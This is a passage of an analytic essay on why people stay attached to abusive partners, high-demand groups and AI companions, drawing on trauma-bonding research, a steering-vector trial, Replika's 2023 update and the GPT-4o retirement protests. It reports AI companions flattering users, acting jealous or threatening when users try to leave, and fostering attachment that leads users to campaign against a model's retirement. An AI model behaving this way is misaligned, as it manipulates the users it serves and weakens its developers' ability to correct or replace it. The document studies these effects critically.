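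The relief was real, but these scores compare how people felt before and after a conversation. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial that looked for a more lasting change. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting daily with a supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and the companion did no better than the journal.

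The two results are compatible because a chat can lift someone's mood for the evening without giving them anyone to have lunch with the next day. First-semester students often have few friends nearby, so a companion may displace the effort of getting to know someone more than it displaces existing contact. A lonely student loses very little by using a companion unless they would otherwise have texted someone, such as a classmate.

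Confiding in an AI companion may be worst for people with few human ties. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes research led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford, in which users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, and the link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. The article concludes that confiding in a machine works "in the wrong direction". But people also confide more when they feel worse, and those with no friends have nowhere else to do it, so the link alone doesn't show that confiding did any harm.

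AI companions can also change how users judge the people they could meet. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Many had turned to it because they lacked support from other people. They said it had improved their well-being, taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well, but had also left them less interested in human romance. Higher standards help a person who would otherwise have settled for someone cruel. But if the standard is a partner who is never tired or busy, O can fall without the person losing any friends, because nobody they could meet seems good enough.

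## Reward, withdrawal and attachment

Some people long to go back even though they have money, work and a life of their own, so isolation can't explain every return. The criminologist Mags Lesiak interviewed 18 women who had suffered repeated domestic violence but did not depend on their partners financially, and who often lived apart from them during the relationship. The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims* (October 2025) reports that the relationships had all safely ended, but most of the women still wanted to return, even though they understood that it would be destructive. Several compared the feeling to craving hard drugs, and three had moved to a new city so that they would be less likely to get back in touch.

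In the model of staying, these women had a reasonable outside option, O, and had already got through the dangers of leaving. The value they saw in the relationship, S, drew them back, along with distress that seemed likely to end if they made contact. Lesiak attributes the craving to their partners' switching between affection and cruelty, which she compares to the unpredictable wins and losses of a slot machine.

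### Why unpredictable rewards keep people trying

Psychologists use the word *reinforcement* for a reward that makes a behaviour more likely. Reinforcement is continuous if the reward comes every time and intermittent if it comes only some of the time. If the rewards stop, animals and people who got them intermittently usually keep trying for longer than those who got them every time.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér et al., 2017) reviews several explanations. The simplest is that people who are used to disappointment take longer to notice that the rewards have ended. For example, someone might give up once their run of failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if the rewards were still coming.

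| Chance of a reward on each try | Failures in a row before giving up |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |

If a man has been kind on nine days out of ten, one cold weekend is enough to suggest that something has changed, whereas if he has been kind on only one day in ten, four cold weeks could still be chance. His partner may go on hoping for kindness that has already stopped, and so overestimate S.

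An older explanation, Abram Amsel's frustration theory, gives emotion a larger part. As Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frustrative nonreward*, an animal feels frustrated when an expected reward does not come, and frustration normally leads it to give up. Under intermittent reinforcement, however, a reward sometimes follows soon after the frustration, so the animal learns to treat expected frustration as a reason to continue. Ivan Pavlov's dogs similarly began to salivate at an electric shock to the leg after he repeatedly followed it with food. If people learn in the same way, a woman whose partner is often tender after a row may come to take a row as a sign that tenderness will follow.

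Rats that have learned to persist in one apparatus also persist in another that requires a different response. The simpler explanation, that rats are slow to notice that one particular reward has ended, does not account for this, so frustration theory probably adds something to it.

The effect is less consistent when the same individual receives both kinds of reward. Lowe and colleagues describe experiments of this sort in which the effect reversed, with people or animals giving up sooner on the unpredictable reward than on the reliable one. Svartdal, who found this reversal in people, suggested that having a reliable reward makes a person less persistent in pursuing an unreliable one. If that is also true of relationships, a woman with dependable friends would give up on an erratic partner sooner than an isolated woman would. That stretches the result a long way, since Svartdal's participants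 were pressing buttons to find out whether they had given the right answer.

Persistence is also different from attachment. A gambler may play a slot machine for hours without grieving when the casino takes it away. A theory of why the women in Lesiak's study missed their partners has to explain how cruelty could strengthen affection.

### Traumatic bonding

*Traumatic bonding* is a strong attachment to an abuser that some psychologists attribute to unequal power and alternating abuse and kindness. Observers have reported such attachments among abused partners, abused children, hostages and trafficking victims. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that no theory of how they form is widely accepted. The best-known theory comes from the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter.

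Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested traumatic bonding theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. In long interviews and questionnaires, the women described the abuse, how intermittent it was, how power was divided between the partners, and how that changed. Dutton and Painter also measured each woman's attachment to her former partner, self-esteem and trauma symptoms, both then and six months later.

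The women's attachment had fallen by about 27% after six months. At that point, the total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variance in attachment, a strong relationship by the standards of psychology. Intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the best predictors, ahead of the women's earlier history and finances.

These results are what the theory predicts, but they don't show that alternating treatment caused the attachment. The women described their relationships after leaving, and those who still missed their partners may have remembered the kindness more vividly, which would make the abuse seem more intermittent. The study also had no comparison group of women who had left non-abusive partners. Many of those women would have missed their partners too, and their attachment might have faded just as slowly.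 The encyclopedia article *Traumatic Bonding* concludes that research on victims' longing for an abuser after separation has not been rigorous enough to settle the matter.

The men described in Lesiak's interviews were charming and often intensely devoted early on, then became verbally cruel and, months later, often violent. They also became affectionate again at times the women could not predict. One woman, Luna, spent hours trying to work out whether she had done something to make her partner "switch". Another, Anna, said that she kept going back because her partner gave her everything she wanted when she pulled away. Trying to leave therefore brought her affection fairly reliably rather than at random, so ordinary reinforcement would teach her to leave and return repeatedly.

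Lesiak argues that the men created these bonds deliberately. The women's accounts can't establish that, because a man who loses his temper and then feels sorry could produce the same pattern without planning it. Her sample is better evidence that craving can persist without the usual material ties, since the women had their own incomes and poverty is an unlikely reason for wanting to go back.

### When the source of fear is also the source of comfort

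In *Political Cults and the Use of Cultic Tactics* (2022), Alexandra Stein, a social psychologist who studies cults, tells the US congressional committee on the January 6 attack that charisma alone is not enough and that high-demand groups depend on a leader who combines "love", or apparent benevolence, with fear.

The British Psychological Society's *Fright without solution?* describes how fear could bind followers to a leader. The leader keeps them afraid of the outside world, a coming apocalypse, punishment or their own sinfulness. Frightened people normally turn to someone they trust, but the leader has already isolated them from everyone else they might turn to. They therefore seek comfort from the leader, who also causes the fear. The comfort never fully works, so they keep seeking it and become more attached. The idea comes from research on infants whose parents frighten them and who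 have no one else to turn to.

In Stein's account, unlike Dutton and Painter's, the leader doesn't have to be unpredictable. A constant threat would be enough if the group were the only refuge. This makes isolation essential, since a follower with a sympathetic sister could go to her instead.

The evidence for the account is thin. In her statement, Stein illustrates it mainly by describing the leaders, structure and ideology of particular groups. She counts the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, among those that fit her definition, but acknowledges that she doesn't know enough about its leaders to say whether they are charismatic. These descriptions can't show that fear made anyone more attached. Attachment might instead increase fear, because a devoted follower may take the leader's warnings more seriously. If fear does increase attachment, the effect must be weak or uncommon enough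 to fit the high turnover that Barker found in the Unification Church. A good test would measure fear and attachment in new recruits every few months and include those who soon left.

### Wanting something more than you like it

The women in Lesiak's study described craving something they knew was bad for them. Addiction research can help explain this by distinguishing *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the urge to have it. This urge often arises in response to a cue, such as walking past a familiar bar, and it can conflict with what the person has sincerely decided to do.

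In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence that wanting a reward is distinct from liking it, much of it from their own work on rats. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas stopped seeking food, but still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they didn't appear to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes this system more sensitive in vulnerable people, so that wanting grows out of proportion to liking.

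Liking doesn't have to fall for wanting to grow. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Unpredictability may also increase wanting. Rats are more strongly attracted to a signal that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food.

The rival explanation is that people return to a drug mainly to end the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that this happens, but point out that withdrawal fades within days or weeks, while people often relapse months or years later. The same may be true of AI companions. Nathan's sadness when he couldn't chat on Character.AI resembles withdrawal, but it had probably passed by the time he downloaded the app again, about a year after deleting it. A cue may have revived the urge, or he may just have been bored.

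If AI companions work like this, people should come to want them more without enjoying them more, and some should even enjoy them less. Robinson and Berridge devised their theory for drugs, but they now think it also applies to some people with behavioural addictions such as gambling. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether it applies to conversation.

### A trial of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most informative test so far in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how hard an AI system tried to form a personal bond while changing as little else as possible. They define *relationship-seeking AI* as AI that jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the relationship.

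Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as lists of thousands of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list that can be added to them. The researchers derived theirs from thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal ones more likely. If the model's list were (2, 5) and the steering vector were (1, −1), adding the vector would give (3, 4), adding half of it would give (2.5, 4.5) and subtracting it would give (1, 6).

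Steering can turn a model's relationship-seeking up or down, and users can't easily change the setting by asking. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as that of a close friend, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The scores of models that had only written instructions moved by about four points.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from a full negative dose to a full positive one. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy, and randomly decided whether the model would remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to a model once and answered more questions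 about a month later.

The table compares people in the four-week trial who had a relationship-seeking version with those who had a relationship-avoiding one. All measures are ratings from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Difference stayed about the same |
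| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for the starting level |

As the theory predicts, attachment rose while enjoyment fell, but the fall was small. People's ratings of how engaging they found relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. The gap between relationship-seeking and impersonal AI also narrowed because people came to find the impersonal versions more engaging. In the twentieth session, people still found relationship-seeking AI more engaging.

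The increase in sadness over time is also hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues measured *separation distress*, meaning sadness or anxiety when contact ends, with a single question each Friday about whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Most of the increase came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people may have had more to be sad about without being more attached than before. The six-point difference between the groups is much stronger evidence, because everyone faced the same ending and was randomly assigned a version.

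Attachment, enjoyment and interest in future companionship all peaked at about half the full dose, and people found the most intensely relationship-seeking version less appealing. Kirk and colleagues also used the AI model GPT-4.1 to score the replies of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by an average of 0.95 points per year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved as if it had received a dose of 0.28, so a further increase would have moved it closer to the dose that produced the most attachment. Training models on people's ratings of short conversations may encourage this rise, because relationship-seeking AI has its greatest advantage at the start.

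### How many people wanted it more and liked it less?

Kirk and colleagues also drew two trend lines from each person's ratings over the month, one for liking, based on how likeable and engaging the person found the AI, and one for wanting, based on how sad they were when the week's conversations ended.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

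The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less most resemble people with an addiction. For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one extra person fell into this group. Kirk and colleagues found one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with relationship-seeking AI, compared with people who had political conversations with relationship-avoiding AI.

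Combining the 23% figure with the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking AI showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding AI. Relationship-seeking probably caused the difference of about four percentage points, and most of the cases would have occurred anyway. The method also counted any rise or fall, however slight, and the jump in sadness during the last week would have pushed many people's wanting upwards. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that 23% of users were becoming dependent.

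Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since someone can be sad to finish a good novel without feeling any urge to start it again. For a more behavioural measure, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose at the end whether to leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single conversation. However, people with relationship-seeking AI were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding AI, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

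The trial couldn't measure voluntary return because participants were paid to come back every day. The closest evidence is that people who had used relationship-seeking AI for a month said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no clear effect on that intention a month later. These results fit a process in which contact creates demand for more contact, although stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour.

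### Did people benefit?

Influence is self-reinforcing only if people come back for reasons other than benefit, so it matters whether these conversations benefited them. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more than relationship-avoiding AI did during each conversation (by 2.5 points out of 100), but this advantage shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connections). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to suggest that even a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation was unlikely.

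People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they relied on the AI more. Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy conversations improved emotional health somewhat and the personal ones did not harm it. This is less certain because participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

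People found relationship-seeking AI more enjoyable, which is a good reason to go back to it even without a health benefit. The more worrying result is that their interest in future companionship was higher even though the enjoyment was fading and their health had not improved.

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Some of the attachment may therefore have been a response to flattery instead of friendliness. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a companion app, because the two will often occur together, but it matters to a designer who wants to keep the warmth and remove whatever makes people dependent.

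### How far the comparison with abuse holds

These models were friendly and never cruel. Each person talked to a version whose dose stayed the same all month, so nobody experienced the alternation that Dutton and Painter consider essential. The trial therefore shows that steady warmth can produce some attachment, but not whether unpredictable warmth would produce more. Testing that would require two companions that were equally kind on average, one consistently and the other erratically. The question matters in practice because some commercial companions act jealous or threatening, particularly when a user tries to leave.

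The balance of power is also different. An abusive partner can hit, humiliate or impoverish someone, while participants in the trial could end the conversation at any time. A company that runs a companion has power over its users because it can change the companion's personality overnight, but participants had no reason to fear this.

Surprisingly, letting the AI remember earlier conversations had mostly null effects, although participants clearly noticed the memory. The women in Lesiak's study said that their partners drew out painful childhood memories and then used them to create intimacy or to humiliate them. If a bond with an AI system depended on this sort of shared history, the versions with memory should have produced much more attachment. Relationship-seeking AI gave people the impression that it remembered them even when it had no memory, which may explain why real memory added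 so little. Four weeks of short conversations may also be too little history to matter.

AI companions seem to produce attachment without the conditions that theories of traumatic bonding require. The attachment in the trial was also mild, far weaker than the craving that made three women in Lesiak's study move to another city.

### The urge to look after a companion

Users may also become attached because the companion seems to need them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) starts from attachment theory, which holds that people in distress seek out someone who makes them feel safe. Users appear to turn to companions in this way. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. The survey covered current Replika users, and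 like other samples of people who stayed, it can't be used to estimate how often a typical new user becomes attached.

De Freitas's new argument concerns a separate tendency, the urge to comfort and protect someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. Unlike a novel or a favourite car, a pet asks for care, and so does a companion that says it is lonely. A user who leaves such a companion may feel that they are abandoning something that appears to be suffering, as well as giving up a source of comfort. In the model of staying, guilt about leaving adds to C even if the user no longer gets much comfort from the relationship.

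An AI companion's invented history may be the closest parallel with Lesiak's interviews. The abusive men told their partners about their own traumatic childhoods, which built intimacy and helped to excuse their abuse. Leaving such a man can feel like deserting someone who has already suffered. A companion's invented history can have a similar effect, whether or not anyone designed it to keep the user from leaving.

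Caring for an AI companion could also draw people away from others without making them less sociable. Someone who spends the evening reassuring a companion may have less patience for a friend in trouble. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after. Teenagers may be too, because they become sensitive to social cues before they are good at controlling their impulses.

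The argument leads to two untested predictions. Appeals for care should hold people longer if they are already attached to the companion. Users who feel responsible for a companion should also withdraw more from other people than equally attached users who don't feel responsible. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they felt sad when the conversations ended but not whether they felt guilty, so their results can't settle either point. A trial could give everyone an equally warm companion and randomly vary only whether it claimed to have needs.

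## What leaving costs

A person who could leave a partner, an employer or a church without losing much has some power over them, even if they never use it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and push for change, which he called voice. Complaints have more influence when the people making them could leave.

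In the model of staying, a higher exit cost lets an influencer treat someone worse without losing them. If the outside option is worth 6, the influencer has to keep S above 6 when the exit cost is 0, but only above 1 when it is 5. A lower exit cost can therefore help people who never leave, which is one reason divorce reform matters to couples who stay married.

Easy exit doesn't always lead to improvement, though. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even when lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of complaining, and government money made up for the lost revenue. Similarly, if the members with the strongest doubts leave a high-demand group first, there may be few people left to argue for milder rules.

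### Material, social and identity costs

The material losses from leaving can include a home, a job, savings or control of a bank account. The social losses are relationships that end or sour. The loss of identity is harder to see. A man who has been an elder for twenty years knows who he is and why people respect him, and if he resigns he may have to conclude that he spent those years teaching things that are false.

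Outsiders can help much more with some of these losses than with others. A shelter can replace a home for a while, but a charity can't make Joanne's mother speak to her again. The loss of identity may be greater for senior members. Many of the former members in the 1994 sample had held some leadership position, so they stood to lose their status as well as their faith.

Past sacrifices are a cost of leaving only if leaving makes them worse. Money that a member gave to a group ten years ago is gone whether she stays or not, while a pension she would forfeit by resigning is an exit cost. However, people often feel that leaving would turn an old sacrifice into a waste, and that feeling can raise the exit cost, C, even if staying wouldn't recover the money.

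### Why strict groups demand sacrifices

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) explains why sensible people might choose a group with strange and demanding rules. He treats a religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation. A full and enthusiastic congregation is more rewarding than a bored one, so people who come for the benefits but contribute little make it worse for everyone else.

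Demands for sacrifice can solve this problem in two ways. They put off the half-committed, since someone with a mild interest in a religion won't shave their head for it. They also make life outside the group less attractive. A member who may not drink or dance has fewer other ways to spend a Saturday night, and is more likely to spend it with the congregation.

Suppose a congregation has 50 keen members who each give it ten hours a week and 50 half-hearted members who each give it two. Suppose also that each member's benefit equals the average number of hours, which is 6. The congregation then bans alcohol and adopts a conspicuous dress code. These rules reduce each member's net benefit by 3, and the half-hearted members leave. The average rises to 10, so the keen members now get 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than they got before, even though the rules have no direct benefit.

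A group can therefore make heavy demands without trapping its members. The demands make leaving harder only if their effects last after a member leaves. A ban on alcohol ends on leaving, and the outside world is then as attractive as before. A member who dropped out of university or broke with old friends has worse alternatives outside the group for years. Iannaccone's theory applies to both kinds of sacrifice, but only the lasting kind makes influence self-reinforcing.

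An experiment tested the theory in a setting without religion (Oxford University Press, 2013). Participants could invest money privately or put it into a shared fund, and they could choose to join a group in which private investments paid less. People who wanted to live off others' contributions tended to avoid these groups. Those who joined put more into the shared fund, partly because private investment had become less profitable. Both of Iannaccone's mechanisms can therefore operate among strangers with no leader or doctrine, although a laboratory game can't show how years of sacrifice affect someone's prospects.

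*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Communes need their members to work for the common good, so one with too many shirkers should collapse. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular ones did not. Sacrifice alone doesn't seem to hold a group together, perhaps because people accept it more readily when they believe that God requires it.

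The result doesn't show that individual members found it harder to leave. A commune can survive for fifty years while most of its recruits leave within two, as long as new ones keep arriving. A long-lived commune also has more time to add rules, so lasting longer could lead to more rules rather than the other way around.

Later evidence casts some doubt on the importance of religion itself. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2019) analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after adjusting for other differences. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. Members might stay because they have put their savings into the land, or owning it might protect the commune from eviction. The study tested the effect of religion, not strictness, so its result doesn't contradict the link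 between strictness and survival that Sosis and Bressler found among religious communes.

### Leaving the group you were born into

Someone who joins a group at 22 usually has parents, school friends and perhaps a qualification from outside it, while someone born into it may have none of these. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) summarises Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn's interviews with former members who had grown up in new religious movements. Many had put off leaving because it would mean breaking with their parents. Many also felt that they had struggled more than other people to find jobs, date and go to college.

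Leaving may therefore reunite a convert with her parents but separate a member's daughter from hers. Groups that practice shunning require that separation, as Claire found at 15.

Shoenberger and Grayburn interviewed only people who had eventually left. But high costs don't necessarily keep most people in. Barker found that most of the first children born into the Unification Church left. They had never chosen the church, and many of them probably valued membership so little that they were willing to lose closeness with their parents. Most of the people Shoenberger and Grayburn interviewed stayed religious in some other way, which may have reduced the identity cost of leaving because they could keep their belief in God.

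### What an abused woman stands to lose

Rusbult's investment model amounts to a simple sum:

commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives.

Investments are whatever a person has put into a relationship, or tied to it, that would lose value if the relationship ended. They include children, a house, mutual friends and years of effort. A woman who scores 6 for satisfaction and 1 for investments is as committed as a woman with those scores reversed, if their alternatives are equally good.

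The condition for staying, S > O − C, can be rewritten as S + C − O > 0, which has nearly the same form as the investment model. The main difference is that C includes punishment as well as investments. A man's threat to take the children or kill his partner if she leaves is not something she has invested, but it can keep her there.

The women in Rusbult and Martz's study had already left their partners for a shelter, but marriage or a lack of money could still tie them to those partners. This helps explain why people who escape once often go back.

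A 26% fall in earnings, like the one in the Finnish study, can reduce the amount a woman is able to save towards leaving by much more than 26%. For example, a woman who takes home €2,000 a month and would need €1,300 for rent, food and bills on her own could save €700 a month, enough for a €1,300 deposit in less than two months. If her income fell by 26% to €1,480, she could save only €180 a month, and the same deposit would take more than seven months.

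### What a user could lose by leaving a companion

People are not shunned for deleting an app, and cancelling a subscription saves money. If AI companions are hard to leave, it must be mainly because users would lose their history of conversations, a personality they have grown used to and the effort they put into shaping it. A company holds all of this. Users may be able to keep a transcript, but the company decides whether the companion stays available.

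If this is right, we would expect users to pay or put up with inconvenience to keep access to a companion. We would also expect those who switch services to try to take the companion with them, and often to be disappointed by the copy. People who have invested more should also find separation harder.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found examples of most of these. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities down to quotations from 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access had come to feel unbearable. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. A third thought they could recreate a character on another service but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. One user couldn't stand waiting for access to return and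 built a replacement for the whole platform with an AI coding tool.

Users also cared about smaller features of their companions. One wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Another repeatedly reminded a character of their shared past because it kept forgetting. This effort may make leaving harder, because the user would have to start over with a new companion.

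Like the earlier Reddit studies, this one can't show how common the experience is. Namvarpour and colleagues relied on a language model to judge which writers were teenagers, and published paraphrases to protect their identities. The accounts do show that leaving a company is different from leaving a companion. The user who built a replacement platform had escaped the company's control but was working hard to stay with the companion. Rules that let people move their data could help them leave a company without helping them leave a companion.

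How much a person loses also depends on what they think the companion is. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes an earlier study by Jaime Banks of people who used Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some saw their companion as an idea or a set of data and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it existed only in that app and mourned its loss as a death. Leaving could therefore mean a much greater loss for one person than for another who had used the same app for just as long.

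### Replika's change in February 2023

A *forced separation*, in which a company withdraws a model or feature, gives some idea of how hard leaving would have been. Researchers can see how users react to suddenly losing all or part of a companion they had no plans to leave. One of the best-documented cases involves Replika, an app where about half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

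On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted and sexted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

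In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a mental health problem | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

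Posts did not turn more negative at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal very probably caused the shift. But much of the reaction was customer anger, and posts about refunds outnumbered posts about mental health by five to one. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad and found that 40 of the writers felt they had lost their Replika altogether.

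A separate survey helps distinguish grief from ordinary annoyance. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. On a scale from 0 to 100, users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their Replika as by losing their favourite app (75 for each). But they expected to mourn the Replika more than any app, car or game character, rating their mourning at 64 for the Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The sample came from Replika's official forums, where devoted users gather, and people are often poor at predicting how they will feel.

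In an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues asked some of them to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Expected mourning averaged 51 if there was no remedy and 39 if the company let users restore the old version. It averaged 16 among people who had the same option to restore but imagined an update that changed nothing. Most of the expected grief therefore remained even when people could undo the change, perhaps because it is hard to forget that a companion has rejected you.

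In another study, the link between feeling that a companion had lost its identity and mourning it was stronger among paying subscribers. This fits the prediction that greater investment makes separation harder, although people may also subscribe because they are already more attached.

Replika's update is an imperfect guide to the cost of leaving by choice. After the update, the companion was still on users' phones but rejected their advances, whereas someone who deletes an app is rejecting the companion. Grief after a forced separation also mixes C with S, because people miss the companion's benefits and also suffer from the break itself.

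### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from most users' menus. Many users complained on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped them through depression. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model would come back. He said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used in their work, and noted how strongly some users had become attached to particular models.

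The switch left people's accounts and old conversations in place, which makes it possible to separate the loss of a companion's personality from the loss of shared history. Many users still felt they had lost someone. Lai quotes one who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A saved history was clearly not enough for these users, although the case can't show how much worse they would have felt without it.

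*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Wu used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from X, dated between August 2025 and March 2026, with the hashtag #keep4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its manner or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personal support in daily tasks or a history of working together. These figures are provisional because checks on the coding are unfinished.

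Even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users had limited control over whether they were talking to it. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whatever model the user had selected. A company can therefore change a companion when the user relies on it most. It may have good reasons, such as handling a crisis better, but the user can't keep the old personality by staying.

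OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that newer models offered more control over personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure can make the remaining group look smaller than it was. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, the group was about 700,000 people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying users, so if one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose it. Even so, the great majority of people who could have kept using GPT-4o had stopped choosing it within six months, so any attachment strong enough to keep people using it was uncommon.

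### Did the loss of choice drive the protest?

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people can exaggerate their feelings in public posts, so these percentages don't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to it.

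People who lost a work tool were harmed too. One wrote that GPT-4o had been a partner in their creative business and that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Someone in that position has learned which instructions work and built a routine around the answers. Even a better model can slow them down for a few weeks, because some of what they learned no longer applies.

Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice was a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest about rights. Among 72 posts that explicitly described losing a choice, 31% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Nearly all of this difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 52% of those also mentioned rights.

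The evidence is too weak to show that loss of choice drove the protest. Lai's figures imply that about 230 posts used the language of rights, and only 22 of them explicitly mentioned losing a choice. The word lists missed many mentions, so the true overlap is probably larger. But someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already complaining about power, so it is not surprising that they also mention rights in the same post.

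Posts that described losing a choice were not clearly more likely than other posts to express grief or betrayal over a relationship (15% against 14%). People may have been making two separate complaints, one about how OpenAI had treated its customers and one about losing a companion. More choice and longer notice might have resolved the first complaint but left much of the second. The Replika experiment is consistent with this, since the option to restore a companion reduced expected mourning but did not come close to eliminating it.

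### What protest can reveal

In August 2025, users who valued GPT-4o campaigned to get it back, and they succeeded. Talking with the model had left some of them willing to campaign for more conversations, which is the basic pattern of self-reinforcing influence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that this makes attachment a safety problem.

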